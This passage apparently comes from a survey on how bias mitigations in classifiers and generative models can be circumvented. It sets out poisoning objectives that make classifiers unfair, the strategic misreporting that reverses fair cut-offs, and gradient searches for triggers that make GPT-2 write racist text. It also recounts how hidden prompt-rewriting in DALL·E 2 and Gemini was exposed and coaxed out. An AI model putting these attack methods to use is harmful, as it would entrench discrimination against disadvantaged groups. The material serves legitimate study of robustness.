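The second result applies to adversarial debiasing, which aims at such independence, but the evidence that training achieves it is only experimental. On US census data, Aalmoes and colleagues could guess sex from an ordinary model's scores with 68% accuracy and race with 61%. After adversarial debiasing, the accuracy of newly trained attack models fell to about 50%. Training new attack models is a fairer test than using the adversary's own score. The result is also more favourable than Elazar and Goldberg's, presumably because a single score can hold much less information than a long representation. Equalised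 odds does not give this protection. A perfect predictor of repayment satisfies it but still has the gap of 0.30 that lets an attacker guess the group with 65% accuracy.

The protection also ends when the recipient learns the outcomes. Suppose the lender approves 45 applicants from each group, choosing those most likely to repay. All 45 approved in A will repay, but only 30 applicants in B will, so the other 15 approvals in B go to people who will default. The parity gap is zero and the decisions alone reveal nothing about anyone's group, but an outsider who later sees which loans went bad knows that those borrowers all belong to B. He and colleagues proved more generally that if outcomes differ between groups, and the predictions are independent of group but still informative about the outcome, then the predictions must carry information about group among people with the same outcome.

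## Fairness-constrained classifiers and people who know the decision rule

A lender can avoid sharing its data with outsiders by training a classifier under a fairness constraint and running it in-house. But applicants still supply the information it evaluates, and outsiders may contribute some of its training records. Without directly modifying the weights, an applicant who knows the cut-off can adjust an application to clear it, and a contributor who knows how the lender trains the classifier can choose records that distort its decisions.

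### Applicants who adjust their answers

*Unfairness Despite Awareness* (Estornell, Das and colleagues, 2021) studied what happens to a fair classifier when applicants misreport features such as their income or number of dependants, and compared it with a conventional classifier that only maximises accuracy. The fair classifier is also penalised for the gap between groups A and B in approval rates, true positive rates or false positive rates. Neither classifier is given an applicant's group when it makes a decision. Lying has a cost that grows with the size of the lie, and applicants lie only if it gets them approved and the cost is within a fixed budget. Lying does not change whether they would repay, and nobody can lie about their group.

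Suppose a lender approves everyone whose score is above some cut-off, and the true scores are distributed as follows.

| Cut-off | Share of A above it | Share of B above it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| 60 | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| 70 | 40% | 35% | 5 points |

A lender's most accurate cut-off is a score of 60, which has a parity gap of 20 percentage points. To be fairer, the lender raises the cut-off to 70, and the gap falls to 5. Suppose every applicant can then add up to 10 points to their score. The cut-off of 70 now approves everyone with a true score above 60, so its gap is 20 again. The old cut-off of 60 would have approved everyone with a true score above 50, with a gap of only 5. Estornell and colleagues call this a fairness reversal.

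It happens because the people shut out by the move from 60 to 70 are all within 10 points of the new cut-off, so they are the ones who can lie their way back in. The move had shrunk the gap by shutting out 30% of A but only 15% of B. For a rule with a single cut-off, letting people lie has the same effect as lowering the cut-off for honest people, so one can predict the outcome by lowering both cut-offs in the table by the same amount.

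Which rule is more accurate can reverse as well. Suppose everyone with a true score above 60 repays and everyone else defaults. Once people add their 10 points, the rule at 70 approves exactly the people who will repay, while the rule at 60 also approves defaulters who make up 10% of A and 25% of B. The rule at 70, which was chosen for fairness, is now more accurate but has the larger gap.

That smaller gap is not obviously an improvement, since it comes from lending to people who will default. The stricter rule, at 70, does better under equalised odds. It satisfies the criterion perfectly because it now approves all repayers and no defaulters in either group, whereas the rule at 60 approves a third of A's defaulters and half of B's. In other cases, though, a classifier trained to narrow a gap in true or false positive rates can show a reversal on that measure too.

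### Stricter and looser ways to be fair

Under the 2021 theorem, there is a range of budgets for which the fair rule becomes less fair than the conventional one if and only if the fair rule's cut-off is higher. The theorem assumes that higher scores go with repayment and with membership of the advantaged group in a fairly regular way. As the score rises, A's share of the people with that score must cross A's share of the whole population only once. The gap between the groups then has a single peak as the cut-off rises from the bottom of the scale to the top.

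Estornell, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Group-Fair Classification with Strategic Agents*, showed that half of the result needs no such assumption. If the fair cut-off is higher than the conventional one, some budget always produces a reversal. With a large enough budget, everyone is approved under either rule and the gap is zero. The conventional rule reaches that point at a smaller budget, and just before it does, its gap is almost zero while the fair rule's is still larger. The theorem by itself is therefore weak evidence of a practical problem, because the reversal it guarantees might happen only at a budget where nearly everyone gets a loan.

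A lender can also narrow a gap by loosening the rule. In the table, a cut-off of 50 has the same 5-point gap as a cut-off of 70. If applicants add 10 points, the looser rule behaves like a cut-off of 40. It stays fairer than the rule at 60 as long as the gap keeps shrinking towards the bottom of the scale. Whether training produces a stricter or a looser rule depends on who is near the accurate cut-off. If group A is overrepresented just above it, a slightly higher cut-off excludes mostly members of A. That narrows the gap with little loss of accuracy, so even a small weight on fairness leads to a stricter rule.

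For the 2021 paper, Estornell and colleagues tested this by predicting which law students pass the bar exam, which communities have high crime and which criminal defendants reoffend. The data on defendants came from COMPAS, a set of records from Broward County, Florida, that fairness researchers often use. When the classifiers used one feature at a time, the fair one nearly always had the higher cut-off. When they used all the usable features, reversals were common in the law school and crime data but infrequent in COMPAS, where the most predictive features were less closely connected to race.

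The 2023 paper used five datasets, four types of conventional classifier and three methods of making them fair. It gives approval rates for three classifiers with two features each, which let readers compare the stricter and looser routes.

| Data | Groups | Conventional classifier | Gap | Fair classifier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | Men / women | 63% / 45% | 18 points | 42% / 39% | 3 points |
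| Community crime | White / non-white | 84% / 26% | 58 points | 62% / 23% | 39 points |
| Law school | White / non-white | 64% / 35% | 29 points | 62% / 51% | 11 points |

On the income data, the fair classifier cut the rate for men by 21 points and the rate for women by 6, and it lost its advantage once people could misreport. The crime classifier also became stricter. On the law school data, the fair classifier raised the rate for non-white students by 16 points and hardly changed the rate for white students. It remained fairer than the conventional classifier across a wide range of budgets. Earlier experiments on the same dataset had produced reversals, so the result depends on the features and training method as well as the population.

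All of these experiments simulated applicants' lies. An algorithm computed each person's best lie, usually with a penalty equal to the distance between the true and reported features. How often reversals happen in practice depends on the actual effort, expense and risk of lying, which these experiments cannot measure.

### Unequal costs, and rules that expect lies

Changing one's features may also be harder for some groups than for others. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) cites earlier work in which it was often harder for people from minority groups. In the example, suppose only members of A can add 10 points. The rule at 70 then approves 70% of A and 35% of B, a gap of 35 percentage points. The rule at 60 approves 80% of A and 50% of B, a gap of 30. Both gaps are larger than any gap among honest applicants, and the rule at 70, which was meant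 to be fair, still has the larger one.

If the lender expects everyone to add 10 points, it can set the cut-off at 80. This approves exactly the people with true scores above 70 and restores the 5-point gap. But an applicant with a true score of 75 then has to lie to get the loan that the lender intends them to have. If the groups differ in how much they can add, shifting a common cut-off generally won't correct for the lies of both.

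*Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) builds such differences into training. The lender commits to a rule, then applicants respond to it, and each group has its own cost of lying. The lender can aim to minimise the error for the group the rule serves worst. How well this works depends on whether the lender has estimated the costs correctly, which is difficult because people who lie successfully rarely report them. Checking documents is a more direct approach because it raises the cost of lying. If applicants' budget for lying is small enough, the fair rule keeps its advantage.

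### Choosing records that bias a model

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to change the trained model. It works on the fine-tuning data of language models as well as on tables of loan applicants. Most early research on poisoning classifiers was about making them inaccurate. In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) instead tried to make them unfair while keeping accuracy high enough that nobody would notice the attack.

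They wrote the attack as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\max_{x_c}\; L(D_{\text{val}}, \theta^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}(D_{\text{train}} \cup \{(x_c, y_c)\},\, \theta)$$

The inner problem is the developer's ordinary training, which finds the weights θ* that best fit the training data plus one poisoned example with features x_c and label y_c. In the outer problem, the attacker adjusts x_c to maximize the loss L on a separate set of clean examples. L is calculated as if every member of the disadvantaged group should be approved and every member of the advantaged group should be rejected. A model with a high L therefore rejects the disadvantaged group and approves the advantaged group.

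The poisoned example x_c affects L only through training, so to improve it, the attacker has to know how the trained weights would shift if x_c moved slightly. For simple classifiers, a formula gives this shift, because training stops where the gradient of the training loss is zero, and the gradient must be zero again after the shift. Evaluating the formula exactly requires the training data and the details of the model.

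Solans and colleagues first attacked synthetic datasets of 2,000 people and then the COMPAS dataset of 6,167 offenders. On COMPAS, the poisoned models denied the favourable prediction to more members of the disadvantaged group who deserved it, and gave it to more members of the advantaged group who did not. Accuracy fell less than fairness. A conventional poisoning attack, designed only to reduce accuracy, had much less effect on fairness.

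In another version of the attack, the attacker has neither the model nor its training data and sends it no queries, but does have other records from the same population. The attacker trains a substitute model on those records and designs the poison against it. The poison did transfer to the real model, but when the poisoned examples exceeded about 20%, its effects became erratic and accuracy sometimes dropped sharply, which a developer would probably notice. The white-box attack did not have this problem. Poison designed on a logistic regression worked well against support vector machines and naive Bayes classifiers, but had a more limited effect on decision trees and random forests. Keeping the model secret therefore gives a developer some protection, though much less than one might expect if similar data are publicly available.

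### Anchoring and influence attacks

Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, proposed one attack that needs no gradients, called the anchoring attack. The attacker picks a rejected member of the advantaged group and places approved members of the same group close to them in the data. The attacker also picks an approved member of the disadvantaged group and surrounds them with rejected members of that group. Training on these added points moves the decision boundary so that the classifier approves more of the advantaged group and rejects more of the disadvantaged group. The attacker can pick targets at random or choose people with many similar neighbours to affect more cases at once.

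Their influence attack uses gradients and an objective with two parts:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \ell_{\text{acc}} + \beta \times \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (z_i - \bar{z})\, d(x_i)$$

Here ℓ_acc is the model's ordinary prediction loss, z_i indicates person i's group, z̄ is its average, and d(x_i) is the person's signed distance from the decision boundary, positive on the favourable side. The sum is large when members of the advantaged group are far inside the favourable region and everyone else is far outside it. The attacker chooses β based on how much they care about fairness relative to accuracy.

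Mehrabi and colleagues ran both attacks on COMPAS, German credit records and a survey of drug use, with gender as the protected attribute. They measured the parity gap and the gap in true positive rates. They added up to one poisoned example for every clean one, which is more than most real attackers could contribute. The influence attack widened both gaps the most. The anchoring attack was faster and generally milder, but in most cases it still did more damage than the earlier loss of Solans and colleagues. Mehrabi and colleagues tested that loss within their own attack procedure, so the result compares only the objectives, not the complete attacks.

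Two teams tried to replicate the work. Tafuro, Lombardo and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, could not reproduce the results from the paper alone and had difficulty even with its code. After reimplementing parts of it and making many assumptions, they found support for three of its five main claims. Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues, in another report with the same title, confirmed that both attacks affect fairness and outperform earlier attacks. By reversing the sign of β, they also used the influence attack to add examples that make a model fairer. The attacks seem to work, but the exact sizes of their effects are less reliable.

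*Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) describes a later, simple poisoning attack on a naive Bayes classifier that takes the person's group as an input. The attacker adds people with random features to the training data, labelling everyone from one group positive and everyone from the other negative. As more are added, the other features become less predictive of the label and the group becomes more predictive. Chan and Tong proved that with enough such examples the classifier will approve everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Their practical version uses a substitute model to choose which real people's labels to change, and it reached the largest possible disparity for several types of model.

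### Whether a fairness constraint makes poisoning easier

All of these attacks targeted ordinary classifiers. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) found that a fairness constraint can make a classifier more vulnerable to attack, even though the constraint forbids the gap that the attacker wants to create.

Chang and colleagues consider an attacker who wants to reduce accuracy. In the weaker version of the attack, the attacker can only choose which genuine records to add to the training data, and cannot change their labels. A biased official who decides which cases to record could do this. The attacker knows the clean training data, the type of model and the fairness constraint. Chang and colleagues trained logistic regressions on COMPAS and added one poisoned record for every ten clean ones. They measured the equalised odds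 gap on clean test data as the larger of two differences between black and white defendants, one in false positive rates and the other in false negative rates.

| Records added | No constraint | Gap limited to 0.1 | Gap limited to 0.01 | Exact equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Random | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Chosen to reduce accuracy | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
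| Chosen to reduce accuracy and strain the constraint | not applicable | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

The limits in the column headings apply to the training data. The models in the last column met their limit through the method of Hardt and colleagues, which adjusts cut-offs by group. All three constraints also reduced the gap on new people when the training data was not poisoned, but with the strongest poison they all left a larger gap than the unconstrained model did, and the strictest constraint left the largest. When the attacker could also falsify labels, the gaps in the bottom row barely changed, to 0.28, 0.39 and 0.55.

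The constraint helps the attacker because it compares the error rates of subgroups, some of which are small. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 people, of whom only 50 are members of B with a positive label. The classifier gets 5 of them wrong, an error rate of 10%, and the rate for A's positives is also 10%. An attacker then adds 100 unusual people to this subgroup, and the classifier gets them all wrong. They make up only 9% of the training data, so an ordinary classifier can treat them as noise. But the error rate for B's positives has risen to 105 out of 150, or 70%. To equalise the error rates, a constrained classifier has to fit the unusual people, make many more mistakes on A's positives, or do some of both.

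The measurements fit this account. The most effective attack put most of its records in the smallest subgroup, black defendants with the less common label. Unconstrained models classified almost none of the poisoned records correctly. Models with the limit of 0.01 classified about 20% correctly, and almost 40% when the attacker added twice as many. Their fit to the clean data worsened as they fitted more of the poisoned records. Accuracy fell most for white defendants, the majority, under the constraint, whereas black defendants bore more of the loss in the unconstrained model.

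These results are good evidence that constraints make a model's accuracy more vulnerable to poisoning, but weaker evidence that they do the same to its fairness. With one poisoned record for every five clean ones, the constrained models did little better than a rule that always predicts the more common label, while the unconstrained models stayed noticeably more accurate. The fairness attack in the bottom row of the table was built specifically against constrained models, and Chang and colleagues did not try an attack on the fairness of the unconstrained model, such as that of Solans and colleagues. In the row where every model faced the same kind of accuracy attack, the loosest constraint still gave the smallest fairness gap, and the gaps under the other two constraints differed from the unconstrained model's by no more than the variation between runs.

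Chang and colleagues also filtered their data unusually, removing hard-to-classify people from the clean training and test sets and making them available to the attacker. They did this because models on the full data barely beat guessing the same label every time. The filtering probably made the attacks look stronger than they would be on unfiltered records. An attack that ruins accuracy also does not quite defeat a mitigation in the sense used here, which requires the model to still do its job, and a lender will investigate a classifier that has become nearly useless.

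### Guarantees against corrupted data

A common defence is to filter out examples that look unusual, for instance those far from the average of examples with the same label. Mehrabi and colleagues designed their attacks to evade such filters by moving each poisoned example back to where it would pass. The attack of Chang and colleagues should be even harder to filter out, because every record in it can be genuine. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) proposes a defence for fair classifiers and reports that it makes them much more robust, but leaves deep neural networks to future work.

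*Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2021) offers a guarantee that holds whichever attack the adversary chooses. The adversary sees all the training data, has unlimited computing power, and may change the recorded group of any fraction η of the people. The paper measures fairness as the lowest group's approval rate divided by the highest group's, so 1 is perfectly fair.

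Such an adversary can hide a large disparity when approvals are rare. For example, a classifier might approve 100 of the 500 people in group B and none of the 500 in group A, so the true ratio of approval rates is 0. An adversary who can change 5% of the 1,000 records relabels 50 of the approved people as members of A. The recorded approval rates are then 50 out of 550 for A and 50 out of 450 for B, a ratio of 0.82. That would pass the four-fifths rule, a US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guideline under which the ratio should be at least 0.8. If the classifier had approved 300 people from B, relabeling 50 of them would have produced a ratio of only 0.16.

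Celis and colleagues therefore add a constraint that excludes classifiers that might look fair only because a few records were changed. They assume that the best fair classifier has a rate above some known number λ in every group. Given λ and the fraction η of records that may be changed, their method finds a classifier whose accuracy is within 2η of the best fair classifier's, and whose fairness ratio misses the target by at most a constant times η/λ. The accuracy bound holds because changing a fraction η of the records can change any classifier's measured accuracy by at most η. The best fair classifier therefore loses at most η on the corrupted data, the chosen classifier is at least as accurate there, and the chosen classifier loses at most another η on clean data.

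They also proved that no algorithm can do much better. None can guarantee accuracy closer than η to the best, and unless λ is above zero, none can guarantee anything useful about accuracy and fairness together. In tests on COMPAS, Adult and synthetic data, their method's tradeoff between accuracy and fairness was similar to or better than that of five earlier methods.

The basic guarantee covers only false group labels, but Celis and colleagues extended it to adversaries who can also change features and outcomes, which covers records like those of Chang and colleagues. One poisoned record for every ten clean ones makes η about 0.09, so the guaranteed accuracy is within 18 percentage points of the best. That gives a lender almost no guarantee, since a rule that ignores the applicants altogether might do as well. At η = 0.01 the loss is at most 2 points, which many lenders could accept. The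 theorem is therefore most useful to a developer who already has some control over where the data come from. The poisoning results suggest applying that control first to sources that supply a large share of a small subgroup, since a source that supplies 1% of all records may supply a fifth of the smallest subgroup.

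## Corrections applied outside the model

The fairness constraints in the previous section shape a classifier's weights during training. Developers can also leave a finished model as it is and change only what goes into it or what comes out. This avoids retraining, but whoever runs the model then decides whether to apply the correction.

### A different cut-off for each group

Hardt and colleagues designed their post-processing method for lenders and others who already have a score and do not want to rebuild it. To choose the score cut-offs, a lender needs past data on scores, group membership and repayment.

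The earlier example has 200 loan applicants, 100 in each group, of whom 60 in A and 30 in B will repay. The lender's score might sort them as follows.

| Group | Cut-off | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 48 of 60 (80%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 60 |
| A | 50 | 54 of 60 (90%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 74 |
| B | 60 | 15 of 30 (50%) | 7 of 70 (10%) | 22 |
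| B | 50 | 24 of 30 (80%) | 21 of 70 (30%) | 45 |

With a cut-off of 60 for everyone, a person who would repay has an 80% chance of a loan in group A and a 50% chance in group B. If the lender lowers B's cut-off to 50, 80% of repayers and 30% of defaulters get loans in both groups, which satisfies equalised odds. The parity gap falls from 38 points to 15, and the rest remains because a larger share of people in A repay.

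With real scores, separate cut-offs alone rarely give both groups the same rates. Suppose the score predicts less well for B, so that a cut-off of 50 approves 80% of B's repayers but also 40% of its defaulters. There may be no cut-off for A that gives the same pair of rates, and the lender then has to add a lottery that makes its decisions about A worse. If a cut-off of 70 approves 70% of A's repayers and 10% of its defaulters, the lender can approve everyone in A above 70 and a random third of those below. That adds a third of the remaining 30% of repayers and a third of the remaining 90% of defaulters, for totals of 80% and 40%.

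Equalised odds therefore limits every group to the accuracy the lender can achieve for the worst-predicted one. Hardt and colleagues count this as an advantage, because poor predictions reduce the lender's profit and give it a reason to improve them. They estimated the effect on profit from 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute, for a hypothetical lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid default. A single cut-off for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, and equalised odds earned 80.2%. A looser rule called equal opportunity, which matches only the true positive rates and needs no lottery, earned 92.8%.

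### Dropping the cut-offs or misreporting a group

The score never changes, so a branch office that receives it can restore the full original disparity by applying a cut-off of 60 to everyone. In the example, nine people in B who would have repaid lose their loans, and the parity gap returns to 38 points. The branch also has a motive to do this, because fourteen fewer defaulters in B get loans and the number of correct decisions rises from 149 to 154 out of 200. On the 2003 credit scores, the same switch would raise profit from 80.2% to 99.3% of the maximum. The incentive that Hardt and colleagues describe works only if someone requires the lender to keep the cut-offs.

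Applicants can also weaken the correction, because their group is one of the rule's two inputs. Nobody could lie about their group in the studies by Estornell and colleagues, but in this example the 14 members of A who score between 50 and 60 can each get a loan by claiming to belong to B. If all 14 do so, the lender approves 90% of A's repayers and 50% of its defaulters. The gap between the groups in false positive rates returns to the 20 points it was under the single cut-off, and the gap in true positive rates is 10 points instead of 30.

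An audit that relies on the reported groups would miss most of this. The lender's records would show that it approved 89% of repayers in A and 83% in B, and about 37% of defaulters in each. These figures are derived from the rule alone, assuming that every applicant knows it. Only data on actual applicants could show how many people would lie to a lender about their race or sex.

### Words added to image requests

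In April 2022 OpenAI gave a limited number of people access to DALL·E 2, a model that makes pictures from a written prompt. Some of them reported biased images. On July 18 OpenAI announced a new technique, applied "at the system level", for prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it. The announcement did not give the two rates behind that ratio, which could have been 1% and 12%, or 8% and 96%.

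OpenAI did not explain the technique either, but users worked it out from pictures of signs. Offert and Phan recount in *A Sign That Spells* (2022) that Andy Baio asked for a sign that same day and ended his prompt just before the sign's wording. Some of the resulting pictures showed people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" or "Asian". According to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022), Richard Zhang of Adobe Research tried something similar and got a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". The obvious explanation was that software had added a word to the end of the prompt, and the model had put that word on the sign. Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine that generated images rarely contain coherent text unless the prompt supplies it.

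An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that when a prompt described a generic person, the system added a race and gender "with weights based on the world's population". Users had already discovered the mechanism through query access alone, but they could not switch it off.

Critics objected that the model was as biased as before. Offert and Phan wrote that the technique "did not fix the model but the user". Casey Fiesler, an AI ethics researcher, called it a band-aid in The Daily Beast but acknowledged that the results were less biased than they would otherwise have been. That improvement is what matters to someone who uses only the hosted service, but the objection matters much more for a model that people run themselves.

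Stable Diffusion, a rival image model, is a file of a few gigabytes that anyone can download. It generates a picture from the prompt as written. Users who want extra words added automatically can write a few lines of code to do it, but nothing requires them to. Bloomberg journalists analysed the model's images in 2023 and, according to Brookings, found that they showed a world run by white male CEOs in which women were rarely doctors, lawyers or judges. Their analysis shows that the downloadable model had strong stereotypes, but it does not measure how much adding words to the prompts would have helped.

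DALL·E 2 also had a correction that would have remained in a copy of the model. Filtering its training images had amplified some demographic biases, and OpenAI adjusted the training data to offset this, so the correction was part of the model's weights.

### Letting a chatbot rewrite the prompt

In DALL·E 3, ChatGPT rewrites vague requests as detailed prompts. People in the images from an early trial were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions to ask for more varied descriptions. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports scores for how closely the rewritten prompts matched the company's aims. The old instructions scored 60.8 and the new ones 64.0, though the scores are meaningful only relative to each other. Adding a second rewrite by a specially trained model raised the score to 77.1, but OpenAI launched with the new instructions alone, partly because that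 was faster. Early versions of the rewriting also added people to scenes that had none.

The amount of correction depended on how a person reached the model. OpenAI's testers used both ChatGPT and the developer API, which sometimes had different mitigations and could give different results. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a setting that lets developers turn prompt rewriting on or off. Google's tool adds descriptive detail in general, but if a company used such a rewriter to add wording about diversity, turning it off would remove that wording too.

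OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports who appeared in images generated from prompts such as "a doctor", which leave gender and race open. DALL·E 3's pictures of individuals showed men 86% of the time and people classified as white 90% of the time. Its successor, which is built into the chat model, showed men 79% of the time and people classified as white 67% of the time. In these tests, a chat model passed the requests to DALL·E 3, so the rewriting was presumably active, and a large imbalance remained despite it. Without figures for DALL·E 3 on its own, one cannot tell what effect the rewriting had.

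The company planned to add more diverse examples to the successor's later training, which would put the correction in the weights. Neither OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 nor its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) gives figures on representation, so they do not show whether the plan worked.

### When the correction misfires

In early February 2024, Google let its Gemini chatbot make pictures of people. Users soon got images of multiracial Nazis and implausible medieval British kings, and Google paused the feature on February 22. Raghavan (2024), writing for Google in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range is plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests.

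Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, did not say what the tuning involved. Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) concluded that Gemini seemed to insert terms such as "South Asian" into prompts before they reached the image model. Its evidence was a description that someone had reportedly coaxed out of Gemini, and that description matched what was known about similar systems. This evidence is weaker than that for DALL·E 2, where OpenAI confirmed the mechanism.

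If Ars Technica was right, the mistake is easy to understand. A rule of the kind OpenAI described checks whether the prompt specifies a race or gender. A request for the founding fathers of the United States specifies neither, but they were all white men. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* defended the general practice by arguing that a chatbot often does not know who is asking, so variety is more likely to satisfy the user. That is a good reason to vary pictures of someone walking a dog, one of Google's examples, but not pictures of historical figures.

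Developers can test for this error separately. OpenAI's 2025 evaluation included prompts whose subjects have known characteristics, and the images matched those characteristics 92% of the time for DALL·E 3 and 97% for its successor. A correction outside the weights is also easier to repair, since a developer can edit an instruction to exempt historical subjects without retraining the model.

### Shifting word probabilities

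Developers can put a similar layer at the output of a language model. A method from Tong, Zemour and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, runs two small models alongside the large one. They trained one of the small models, the expert, on sentences that contradict stereotypes and the other, the anti-expert, on sentences that express them. At each step, the software combines the three models' probabilities for the next word:

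$$\tilde{P}(w) \propto P(w) \left(\frac{P^{+}(w)}{P^{-}(w)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here P is the large model's probability for the word w, P⁺ is the expert's and P⁻ is the anti-expert's. The number α sets the strength of the correction, and ∝ means that the software rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the text so far is "The woman worked as a".

| Next word | Large model alone | Expert ÷ anti-expert | Corrected, α = 1 |
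|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 40% | 0.5 | 22% |
| doctor | 10% | 2 | 22% |
| any other | 50% | 1 | 56% |

The large model's weights are unchanged, so anyone who runs it without the two small models, or sets α to 0, gets the original 40% and 10%. Setting α to −1 gives 59% for "nurse" and 4% for "doctor", so the same software can strengthen the stereotype. These results follow from the formula alone.

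Tong and colleagues measured the effect of the correction when it is switched on. They trained the small models on about 500 to 1,000 sentences for each side of a stereotype, which took around five minutes. They then applied these models to two language models, OpenAI's GPT-2 Medium and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. Several measures of gender, race and religious bias improved, but language quality fell somewhat.

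The best correction strength, α, depended on the measure. The model's rate of preferring stereotyped completions was closest to the ideal of 50% at α = 1, while the distance between its word probabilities in biased contexts was smallest at α = 3. Tong and colleagues chose α = 1 because higher values damaged the model's language more. Fine-tuning the large model directly on the same kind of sentences took about 20 minutes and gave slightly better results, although each result comes from a single run. Fine-tuning also puts the correction in the weights, so a user can't leave it out by accident.

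### Moving the correction into the weights

In 2020, *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks*, by Savani, White and Govindarajulu, proposed debiasing models that somebody else had already trained. The paper's intra-processing methods take a trained model and some data, usually not the original training data, and produce new weights. Gallegos and colleagues later used "intra-processing" for changes made while a language model writes. In one of Savani and colleagues' examples, a court has bought a tool for predicting reoffending. The court may have no right to see the training data, but it has records of its own cases.

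Savani and colleagues' methods search for weights that give the highest accuracy while keeping the measured bias below 0.05. Any model over that limit scores zero. The simplest method multiplies every weight by a random number close to 1, repeats this many times and keeps the best version. Another adjusts one layer of the network at a time. A third trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how biased the model's predictions are on a small batch of cases. Because the measured gap between groups has no usable gradient, ordinary training reduces the critic's estimate instead. Savani and colleagues also adapted Zhang and colleagues' adversarial method to start from a trained model.

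Savani and colleagues compared these four methods with three kinds of post-processing, including that of Hardt and colleagues, on COMPAS, US census records and data from a Portuguese bank. Intra-processing did considerably better overall, and sometimes even on the fairness measure that a post-processing method targets. The comparison was somewhat uneven, as they acknowledge, because only their own methods optimised the score used to judge the results. Models that met the limit on the data used for the search sometimes exceeded it on new cases.

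In a harder test, a network had to recognise whether a celebrity in a photograph was smiling, without racial bias. The method with the critic reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for smiling and unsmiling faces) between 0.905 and 0.917, while random changes to the weights reached at most 0.591. However, the networks started at about 0.53, barely better than guessing, so much of the gain probably came from learning to recognise smiles at all.

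They also trained the same kind of network from ten random starting points and found that its bias varied about ten times as much as its accuracy. A model that becomes more biased after retraining may therefore have lost a correction, or the change may come only from its random starting point. It takes several runs to tell whether someone has undone a mitigation.

Each intra-processing method returns new weights and a cut-off chosen to go with them. A user who runs those weights with the usual cut-off of 0.5 loses part of the correction. The cut-off is the same for both groups, so an applicant cannot get an easier one by misreporting their group. But the networks received the group as a feature, so a false answer could still change the score.

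Someone who downloads the corrected weights gets most of the correction without installing anything, and has to alter the weights to remove it, which may not take much effort. Savani and colleagues set their methods to run for about half an hour on the tabular data, and a user with the weights and some labelled cases could run a similar search that optimizes only for accuracy. The researchers did not test how much of the bias this would restore. If the original weights are also available, a user can download those instead.

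## Inputs that draw biased answers from aligned language models

A user who cannot change a bias correction in a model's weights may still be able to get around it by choosing what to type. Most chatbots are aligned, meaning their developers trained them to be helpful while declining harmful requests and avoiding stereotypes. Researchers call an input designed to get past this training a jailbreak. Anyone who can query the model can try to write one by hand, so the value of using gradients to search for one depends on how well handwritten jailbreaks already work.

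### Inputs found with gradients

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a trigger, a short string of text that would make a language model produce racist output whatever the user wrote after it. They searched on the smallest version of GPT-2. They needed only thirty racist statements, which they wrote themselves, to define the target, and they used a loss that falls as the model becomes more likely to produce such statements.

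The search starts with a repeated filler word and replaces one token at a time. For each position, it estimates how much every possible replacement would change the loss:

$$(e' - e)^{\top}\, \nabla_{e} L$$

Here e is the list of numbers that represents the current token inside the model, and e′ is the list for a candidate replacement. The gradient has one entry for each number in e instead of one for each weight. The software then runs the model on the candidates with the lowest estimates and keeps the best. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so testing every candidate for one position would take about 50,000 runs.

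The search returned a trigger of six tokens that make no sense to a reader. With the trigger in front, 63 of 100 samples contained an explicitly racist statement, compared with 2 of 100 when Wallace and colleagues used only one word from it. The full trigger also worked on a version of GPT-2 about three times as large, which had played no part in the search, and 58% of that model's samples were explicitly racist. So finding the trigger required white-box access to one model, but anyone who could enter text could then use it.

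Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation*, used the same kind of search both to create bias and to reduce it. They measured regard, which is how favourably a text presents the person it describes. Let F(r, g) be the total log-probability that the model gives to sample texts with regard r when the prompt mentions group g and the trigger comes first. To turn the model against group A and in favour of group B, the search maximises

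$$F(\text{neg}, A) + F(\text{pos}, B) - F(\text{pos}, A) - F(\text{neg}, B)$$

To reduce bias, it maximises F for neutral and positive texts about both groups, minus F for negative texts about both.

Sheng and colleagues generated 1,000 texts from the small version of GPT-2 for each group and type of trigger, and used a set of classifiers to label regard, meaning how favourably each text portrayed the group. For gender, race and sexual orientation, triggers designed to induce bias could widen or reverse the existing gap in negative texts, while triggers designed to reduce bias always narrowed it. Inducing negative texts about White people was harder than inducing them about Black people. A trigger that reduces bias, like an instruction in a system prompt, works only until someone who controls the conversation record removes it.

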